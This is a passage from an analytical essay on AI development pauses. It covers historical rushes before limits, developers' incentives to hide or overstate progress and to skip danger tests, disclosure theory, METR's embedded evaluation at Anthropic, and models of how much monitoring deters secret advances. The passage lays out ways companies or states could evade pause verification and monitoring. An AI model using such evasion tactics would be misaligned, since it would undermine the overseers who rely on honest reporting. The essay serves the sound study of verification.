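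The Mutsu is only weak evidence of a sprint. Japan had started the ship long before the conference, and reports from the time concern its status rather than the speed of the work. The argument over the ship was also about more than naval strength. Old Tokyo, a website on Japanese history, describes the public's special affection for it, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Japanese planners were already demanding a fleet at least 70 percent as large as the American one. But Japan gained a large and lasting benefit from having nearly finished the ship, since it kept a battleship that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

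### Cutting timber before the woodpeckers arrive

The most careful measurement of a rush comes from the pine forests of North Carolina, where the arrival of an endangered bird triggers a conditional obligation. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species that lives on their land, but they may cut down every tree before the species arrives.

The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, though it will use trees of 40 to 70 years when it has to. One colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber that could not be cut. The limit had no announced start date, so an owner's only warning was colonies nearby. Birds can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home.

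*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) used a government survey of 1,199 privately owned forest plots. Surveyors visited each plot in about 1984 and again in about 1990, and owners had cut 385 of them in between. Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot and estimated how the chance of cutting varied with that number, holding constant the age and value of the trees, the quality of the site, the species of pine and the type of owner.

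The owner of a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had an estimated 44.1 percent chance of cutting it during the six years. With 171 colonies within that distance, which was typical where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9 percent. For 30- and 70-year-old stands, the difference was about six percentage points. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees up to 3.3 years younger on average, and Lueck and Michael think this is probably because a few owners cut much earlier.

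Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres, at most 1.6 percent of the 961,000 acres of suitable forest. That might still have housed 25 to 76 colonies, in a state where the main population had fallen to 371. The results for colonies within 10 and 15 miles were statistically significant, but those for colonies within 5 miles were not. Lueck and Michael suggest that the Act may already have prevented cutting on some of the nearest plots, which would hide part of the effect. They also could not say whether the Act harmed the birds on balance, because nobody knows how much forest it saved.

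Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (2004) supports the main finding. It found that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear the whole stand when they did. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), an earlier paper by one of the two economists, found the response only among timber companies, not among other private owners. That would make sense if companies watch the regulations more closely.

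Cutting early gives owners a lasting gain, because they keep the timber money whatever happens later and the cleared land will not attract woodpeckers for decades. Rushing also required little sacrifice. The best age to cut a purely commercial forest is 30 to 35 years, so many owners who cut older stands gave up scenery or hunting but earned more from timber. The response was surprisingly small given these incentives.

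Lueck and Michael also mention that in early 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months. The figure comes from a newspaper article, so it deserves less weight than the forest data, but the case more closely resembles a rush before an announced rule.

### Stockpiling before export controls

The evidence from AI hardware is more recent and much less clear. In October 2023 the US government announced wider controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which took effect a month later. Ann Cao of the South China Morning Post reports that China imported $4.3 billion of such equipment that October, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. Buyers can rarely order and receive these machines within a few weeks, so many of the purchases must have started before the announcement.

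Other firms also seem to have acted on expectations. Early in 2023 the South China Morning Post reported unusually large orders to Japanese suppliers, partly because buyers feared restrictions that Tokyo had not yet officially begun to prepare, though it said there was little hard data at the time. The size of the rush as the Japanese rules approached that summer depends on the comparison. Imports of Japanese equipment in June were 41.6 percent higher than in May but 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

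Totals over longer periods have the same problem. Mobile World Live, a trade publication, reports that China imported $21.6 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2022 and $18 billion in the same months of 2023. Imports were weak in the first part of 2023, so some of the surge later that year may have been delayed purchases rather than early ones. Imports rose sharply again in 2024, while industry spending worldwide fell 9.8 percent in the first half of the year. That points to a cause specific to China, but Chinese firms were also building more factories, which would have needed machines with or without export controls.

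The strongest single sign of a rush comes from the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre, attributes the surge in Dutch exports to China to purchases from ASML ahead of the controls, and says the company's quarterly reports show this. Each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so a few dozen extra sales can move national trade figures.

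China's imports of finished chips are weaker evidence. They rose 10.4 percent in 2024, to about $385 billion, and Silicon UK's *China Chip Imports Surge Ahead Of New Export Controls* attributes the rise to stockpiling. But that total covers every kind of chip, including those for cars and phones. The Star's *Chip war* (2024) reports almost the same growth, 10.5 percent, through November, before the new American controls that December had most of their effect. There was no obvious spike around that time.

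How long the gain lasts depends on what a firm bought. Chips lose value as better ones appear, but a chipmaking machine can keep producing them for years after its supplier stops selling. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the controls limited China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term but strengthened its push for self-sufficiency. The stockpiles may have given China more time for that effort, though trade figures alone cannot show how much.

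### Limits that set off no visible rush

A list of well-known rushes makes them seem more common than they are, because historians have less reason to write about a limit that nobody tried to beat. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, did not set off a rush. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. The United States had carried out no tests above ground since June, and the Soviet Union carried out none of any kind that year.

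Two differences from 1958 probably explain this. Both countries had just finished the most intense two years of testing in history, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, so a weapons laboratory that missed the deadline could continue testing underground at greater expense. However, the Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the prospect of a permanent ban on atmospheric tests among the reasons for the record American total in 1962. If so, there was a rush, but it came the year before the treaty was signed.

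The United States also did not speed up its nuclear testing before the moratorium of October 1992. It carried out eight tests in 1990, seven in 1991 and six in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had stopped testing, so there was little to gain from getting further ahead.

In 1992 the government drafted woodpecker guidelines that halved the area of old forest each colony needed, and in 1995 it began promising landowners no further restrictions if they protected the birds they already had. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a 2004 draft paper by Lueck and Michael, surveyed 530 landowners about the years 1993 to 1997 and found little evidence of early cutting. Lueck and Michael think the softer rules may have removed the incentive, but they warn that their new data described the forests in less detail. The survey also left out timber companies, the only owners who had responded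 to the rules in Michael's earlier study, and that alone could explain why the two studies differ.

The incentive explanation is more believable because owners who rake up fallen pine needles and sell them for gardens did not cut early. That business works well alongside woodpeckers, so these owners presumably held off because the restrictions would have cost them less.

In the Pacific Northwest, harvests on federal land fell sharply after lawsuits over the spotted owl began to succeed in 1988. Lueck and Michael had expected this, because the managers who decide when to cut timber on public land do not keep the proceeds, so they have little reason to cut it before a restriction takes effect.

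The broadest study of the Act found no evidence that it changed the number of building permits. In *The Cost of Species Protection*, Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues (2025) combined nationwide data on land sales and building permits, and compared parcels with identical histories of protection. They concluded that the Act could have harmed the owners of only an extremely small number of parcels. This doesn't contradict the forest studies, since an owner needs no building permit to fell trees, but it does suggest that the behaviour of a few hundred owners near woodpecker colonies is a poor guide to how landowners behave in general.

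### How much of this applies to AI?

The cases support the basic worry about sprints. When a limit lets people keep whatever they have finished, some hurry to finish more, often before any official announcement. Importers of Japanese equipment did this, and the weapons laboratories probably did in 1958. A government that plans to announce an AI pause without notice could therefore still face a sprint if developers have watched the political debate for a year.

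A rush may also be hard to see in the obvious statistics. The United States prepared for the 1976 limit by changing what it tested, while the number of tests stayed flat. Similarly, outsiders who tracked only an AI developer's chip purchases would not see it move compute from serving customers to research.

The comparison is weaker on speed. A weapons laboratory with devices almost ready could fire dozens of them in ten weeks. An AI developer could use the same time to finish a training run already under way, but it would struggle to design and complete a new one. Graves's request for 18 months suggests that the length of notice decides which projects a party can finish, an effect the two-developer example leaves out.

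These cases also don't all involve a race. A forest owner who cuts early wants to avoid a private loss and doesn't care whether the neighbour has more trees. The Chinese firms were stocking up before a rival's government cut off their supplies, which is different from two rivals agreeing to stop together. Only the arms control cases resemble a joint pause, and they involve governments, which had no customers to lose. AI companies do, so they might respond less to the same amount of notice. But the prize for getting ahead could also be larger, which would increase the response, and there is no good historical basis for weighing these two effects.

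Most importantly, a more capable model built in a rush before an AI pause may stay in use throughout the pause, when it could cause an accident. Keeping the results of an extra nuclear test during a moratorium doesn't make an accident more likely.

An AI pause would probably cause a dispute like the one over the Mutsu. Developers build models in stages, and a model that has completed its first training stage may still need months of further training and safety tests before anyone can use it. If a pause allows finished models and forbids unfinished ones, each company will want "finished" defined to include its own latest project. The delegates in Washington spent about a month deciding whether a single ship was finished, and a ship is easier to inspect than a model.

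## Who gains from hiding progress, and who from exaggerating it?

AI progress is harder for outsiders to observe than shipbuilding, because the best evidence of it is on the developer's own servers. Developers know how their models did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that much of what they know never reaches outsiders. This gap may widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers were asked what companies would do with models good enough to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20 percent expected a public release. Some interviewees thought that leaks and a culture of boasting would work against secrecy.

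A developer can therefore understate or overstate its progress. Which of these benefits it depends on what triggers the pause, who has to stop, and whether the developer is ahead.

### How the trigger changes the incentive

In the table, the leader and the follower each care only about their position in the race, but law and conscience would restrain many real companies.

| Trigger | Leader | Follower |
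|---|---|---|
| A developer's own model fails a danger test | Hides the failure if it alone must stop. Overstates the danger if everyone must stop, because the pause protects its lead. | Hides the failure if it alone must stop, or if a joint pause would keep it in second place. Overstates the danger if it is losing ground and a joint pause would halt the leader. |
| The follower comes within a set distance of the leader | Overstates its own progress so that the gap looks too wide for a pause. Hides some of it if it wants a joint pause while it is still ahead. | Hides its progress so that a joint pause never starts and it can overtake. Overstates its progress if only the leader must stop, or if the leader is pulling away. |
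| Enough parties join | Hides a recent advance so that followers sign without knowing how large a lead they are locking in. Overstates its lead if it wants them to refuse. | Hides its progress to stay off the list of developers that must stop. Overstates it to make its signature necessary and win concessions. |

The two-developer example, in which each point of lead was worth $10 million a month during a 24-month pause, shows what a follower could gain by hiding progress. Suppose B is now 15 points behind A but gains 12.5 points a month to A's 10, and both must stop once the gap shrinks to 10 points, which takes two months. If B reports its progress, the pause holds it 10 points behind for two years, which costs it $2.4 billion. If B hides its progress for another four months, it draws level and avoids the whole loss. If it hides its progress for longer, B is ahead when the pause starts.

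Now suppose only A must stop, and B is 15 points behind and no longer gaining. B could claim to have closed the gap to 10 points. If A believes this and stops, B, advancing 10 points a month, catches up in a month and a half.

Under the opposite rule, a leader pauses only while it is comfortably ahead. Followers would again want to hide their progress, because the leader stays paused as long as they seem far behind.

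Alaga and Schuett worried that a laggard might dishonestly trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might do so to delay its competitors. The leader's motive seems to hold in more cases, because a pause that freezes everyone automatically protects a lead, while a laggard gains only if it would otherwise have fallen further behind or can learn the leader's methods in the meantime. Faking a failure would probably require several teams to keep quiet. Alaga and Schuett propose running tests transparently enough for other researchers to check them, and protecting whistleblowers.

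### The price of reporting a failed test

Under Coordinated Pausing, one developer's failed test stops work at all of them. Alaga and Schuett think a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. With five developers, one report could cause five such losses, and the other four would know whom to blame. Only the reporting company gets the bad publicity and has to contain and repair the model, and it may be the last to restart.

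The easiest way for a company to avoid reporting a failed test is not to run the test. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 20 percent chance of failing and expects a pause to cost it $3 billion. Running the test has an expected cost of $600 million, on top of the time and staff. A company that skips the test can truthfully state that it knows of no dangerous result. It also stays ignorant of a danger that could ruin it, so a careful company would test anyway, but the agreement has made testing more expensive. Alaga and Schuett already expected some developers to skip tests simply because testing takes time.

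A warning can also help a rival by revealing how far the developer has got. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while others fixed them. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of this problem, though Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

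In Ding's model, a laboratory privately learns whether it has proof of a dangerous capability and whether it has reached a research milestone. If it publishes the proof, defenders can reduce the danger. But a rival knows that advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so it may infer that the laboratory is more likely to have reached the milestone and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory most because it has a valuable lead to lose.

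Advanced laboratories therefore keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, among laboratories with proof of a danger, 18 percent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot see but that reaches somewhat fewer defenders. Reporting rises to more than 30 percent for both groups, and the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. Rewards for reporting are riskier. A moderate reward lowers the chance of an accident, but a large one raises it because the rival then speeds up after every warning.

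These percentages come from invented inputs, so they show only the direction of each effect. That direction can reverse if the leader is too far ahead to catch, because news of its progress then discourages the rival and the leader has reason to advertise. Ding's model contains no pause. A joint pause that took effect at once would leave the rival no time to speed up, which would remove this reason for silence. That reason would remain if the agreement had a notice period or left out a serious rival.

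### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Hidden progress can undermine an agreement, but more openness does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

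The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. With n teams, and with 1 as the maximum:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
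- If every team knows every capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

For two teams, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Strong enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

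Ignorance is always safest here, but a developer that tests its models can hardly avoid knowing something about its own capability. The practical comparison is therefore between the last two rows, and neither is always safer. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay in front. Weak teams are the danger when capabilities are private, because they know they must take risks to win. A weak team can win only if the others are weak too, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens.

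The highest score always wins in that model, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state with score k beats a rival with score k′ with probability

exp(mk) / [exp(mk) + exp(mk′)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95 percent of the time.

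When the model includes luck, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the ranking changes when decisiveness (m) reaches 6. Below that level, states that discover a wide gap compete less, and even close rivals gain too little from cutting precautions.

A joint pause probably makes a race more decisive, because it locks in even a small lead. Publishing every team's exact position shortly before a pause might therefore do harm that it would not do at other times. Neither model can settle this, because neither includes a pause or a choice about what to reveal.

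Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples of exaggerating and hiding progress. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. But the US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

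These few cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they are weak evidence for it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports results that point the same way, at least on boasting. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. They took more risks when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. Khrushchev's boast backfired because nothing obliged the United States to slow down when a rival seemed close. A rivalry trigger that binds only the leader would create that obligation and make boasting much more attractive.

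### Why a developer that complies might still hide

A party that keeps its promises may also have good reason to keep inspectors out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay to arm, with some chance of success, and the watcher has some chance of noticing. The first state can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors, but inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement that would help the watcher in a war or an arms race.

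If the watcher can see enough from outside, the two states can reach an agreement without inspections. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspections also expose other secrets, an agreement requires enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

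Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him. The disputed sites included his palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him, and the same agency had hidden the weapons programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

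A party may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how little the British forces had. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The limits on battleships avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could see large ships being built.

The records that would prove an AI company had stopped training could also reveal its methods to competitors, or show investors that it was further behind than they thought. A company that refuses access during a pause may therefore be cheating, protecting a trade secret or hiding its lack of progress, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

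Better inspection methods can ease this conflict. American negotiators of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, propose a similar device for AI, a secure processor that would check a chip's work against agreed rules and keep everything else confidential. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a developer had complied without revealing anything else, but they judge that the proofs require too many resources for all but narrow uses.

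### Would silence give a developer away?

Economists have a general reason to expect less hiding than this. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, the seller with the best goods will do so. Buyers then know that the silent sellers have something worse, and lower their estimate of those sellers' goods. The next-best seller now gains by speaking, and this continues until only the worst seller is silent. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument, called unravelling, in 1981. It implies that, under a danger trigger, developers with safe models would prove that their models are safe, and everyone would treat a silent developer as if its model had failed.

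According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the unravelling result holds if the sender can prove any true claim. An AI developer can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, so rivals should doubt any boast that comes without a demonstration. But it is much harder to prove that no stronger model exists on another server, or that a model's poor test score reflects its full ability. A danger trigger depends on these negative claims, so unravelling should limit exaggeration of progress more than it limits hiding.

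The audience must also know that the developer has something to disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists doubt about this as one of two classic reasons why unravelling is incomplete. An audience in doubt can't tell a company that never ran the test from one that ran it and hid the result. Compulsory tests on a fixed schedule would remove the excuse of having no result to disclose.

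The other classic reason is that disclosure can itself harm a firm. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive this harm unless some firms would lose more by proving their news than by letting everyone assume the worst. Sending a test score to an auditor would rarely do that much harm, but revealing how a leading model works might. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests reducing the harm by telling auditors and regulators first and publishing after a short delay.

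Unravelling works when every small improvement in the audience's opinion gets the sender a slightly better response. An ordinary pause also breaks this condition, because it is either on or off. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences with only a few possible responses, from whom senders can often keep some information back. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a government orders a pause only if it expects more than 60. If every developer is silent, the government expects 50 and does nothing. A developer at 95 escapes notice, and one at 5 has no reason to disclose this because it is already free to continue. If the government instead slowed each company in proportion to the danger it expected, the developer at 5 would gain by proving its result, and the unravelling could begin.

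Finally, people have to be suspicious of silence, and often they aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who said nothing. AI pauses would be rare, so governments would get little feedback to learn from.

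Governments could agree to count a missing result as a failed one. That would work well for a standard test that any developer can run cheaply. For broader inspections, it would risk repeating the American mistake of treating Iraq's secrecy as evidence of weapons, because a developer refusing inspection to protect valuable secrets would look just like one hiding a dangerous model, even if its own model were safe.

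## Could hidden progress be caught soon enough to deter it?

Parties to a pause will want to know whether any of the others is secretly continuing the paused work. They have to find out while they can still respond, and a party tempted to cheat has to expect to be caught that early.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model once a company has released it, but by then the company's staff may already be using a stronger one to build its successor. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that people who watch only product launches miss a more important date, when most employees get a new model.

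Data centres are harder to hide than models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only at large sites, so a government that looked harder would find more. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the cooling equipment is visible. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model.

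Skilled people are scarce too. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the researchers who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview a sizable share of them.

A few outsiders now have inside access to a frontier AI company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The proposal is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. By then, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes'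 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already been studying Anthropic since August, and its work shows that an evaluator with inside access can learn a lot, though little of it may reach anyone else. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

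METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR either. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 that score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

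METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. An outsider who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed a doubling in the speed of progress.

Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason is serious in a close race, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. But a rival government would be very unlikely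 to accept those conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them.

The same work lets us compare Anthropic's public and private estimates. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

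METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

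The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny, and nobody needs to suspect Anthropic of lying. But if a pause started at a speed-up of two, that difference would decide whether everyone had to stop, and only the developer would have had the figures in August.

The delay is more worrying. METR published its estimate in November 2026, about a year after the acceleration it measured, which began after October 2025. Anthropic had acknowledged a speed-up in the meantime, and nobody had asked METR to raise an alarm as early as possible, so a dedicated inspector could probably raise one sooner. But Anthropic had volunteered for inspection, and even then its cooperation had limits. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between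 capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A pause that stops capability research but lets safety research continue would need that check.

METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, have let METR test internal models, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published. An evaluator that polices a pause would need the right to report a breach to the other parties without the developer's consent.

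### Which checks are ready?

Embedded evaluators can only examine developers that let them in. A full verification system would also have to find work at undeclared sites and track the chips it requires. The table roughly summarizes the main methods.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Could start at once if the host allows it |
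| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible, with the chipmakers' cooperation |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use, but less reliable for small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of many kinds | Long established in other fields |
| Resident auditors and automated code review | Forbidden research at known developers | Auditors have precedents; the software still needs work |
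| Secure processors attached to AI chips | What the chips are doing | Still needs development |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Scher and Thiergart were still fairly optimistic, because governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. For example, an inspector who can walk through a data centre has less need of a chip that reports its location. But more access also lets inspectors see more secrets, which is the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control.

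Secure processors like those Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose could reduce that burden. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that before rival countries could trust such a processor, they would have to agree on a design, monitor its production and test samples of the finished devices. Random testing can be quite effective. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors closely examined a random one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device.

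Chips suit this kind of control because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, three firms produce the high-speed memory AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips. They conclude that governments could track new chips and supervise known data centres even if dangerous work came to require less compute. Hidden data centres would then be much harder to find, because smaller ones look like ordinary buildings.

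Research is even harder to monitor. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need much more compute to reach the frontier.

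Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Resident auditors have a precedent in the inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The precedent for short-notice inspections is less encouraging, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand one at any site in another member state.

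### How much monitoring would deter a secret advance?

None of these methods would catch every breach, but they may not have to. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. In the paper's scenario, two rival countries, A and B, agree to stop capability research for 36 months while their safety research continues. B starts six months behind. At each review date, both countries choose whether to keep the agreement or advance in secret.

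Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for having sole control of AI, which the two would share equally if both paused or both raced. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions produce four payoffs:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
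| **A pauses** | A: 2.5, B: 2.5 | A: 0.6, B: 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A: 3.2, B: 0.6 | A: 1.0, B: 1.0 |

For instance, if B advances and A does not respond, B has an 80 percent chance of getting the full value of 5, for an expected value of 4, or 3.2 after development costs. If both pause, B has a 90 percent chance of getting 3 (survival plus half the control), which leaves 2.5 after costs. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0. The two developers with six months' notice faced the same dilemma.

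Monitoring gives the other country a chance to respond. If A discovers B's secret advance in time, A restarts its own research and B gets only the 1.0 that comes from an open race. Gan defines "in time" as before B catches up with A's frozen models, so A's response window is B's catch-up time, which is twelve months at the start of the pause. Gan simply assumes that B would also have twelve months to respond to a secret advance by A.

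Compared with keeping the agreement, B gains 0.7 if cheating works and loses 1.5 if A finds out in time. Cheating stops being attractive when A's chance of finding out in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Suppose that monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month while a secret advance is under way. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, the countries need

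m ≥ ξ / w, with ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

where T is the payoff from an unanswered secret advance (3.2), C the payoff when both pause (2.5) and R the payoff from an open race (1.0). The quantity ξ measures the temptation to cheat, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Dividing by a window of twelve months gives 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The detection rate needed for deterrence is surprisingly low. If a secret project had 100 staff, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of reporting it to inspectors who believed them, reports would arrive at a rate of about 0.042 a month, which is enough. The rate would be too low if AI systems did most of the work and only 20 people knew about the project. Scher expects AI to take over much of this research and notes that AI systems are harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely raises fewer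 legal and moral objections.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, one finding a month would cost each country 27, so 0.032 findings a month would cost 0.86. Since each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month (1.5/27). An agreement is possible only if the rate that deters cheating is no higher than the highest rate both countries will pay for.

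But deterrence here means only that cheating brings no gain on average. At 0.032 findings a month, a secret advance that begins on the first day still succeeds 68 percent of the time. That is a serious risk if B cheats anyway, perhaps because its leaders value control more than Gan assumes or underrate the inspectors. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Even if the countries put that whole gain into monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed about half the time.

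### Why time works against the agreement

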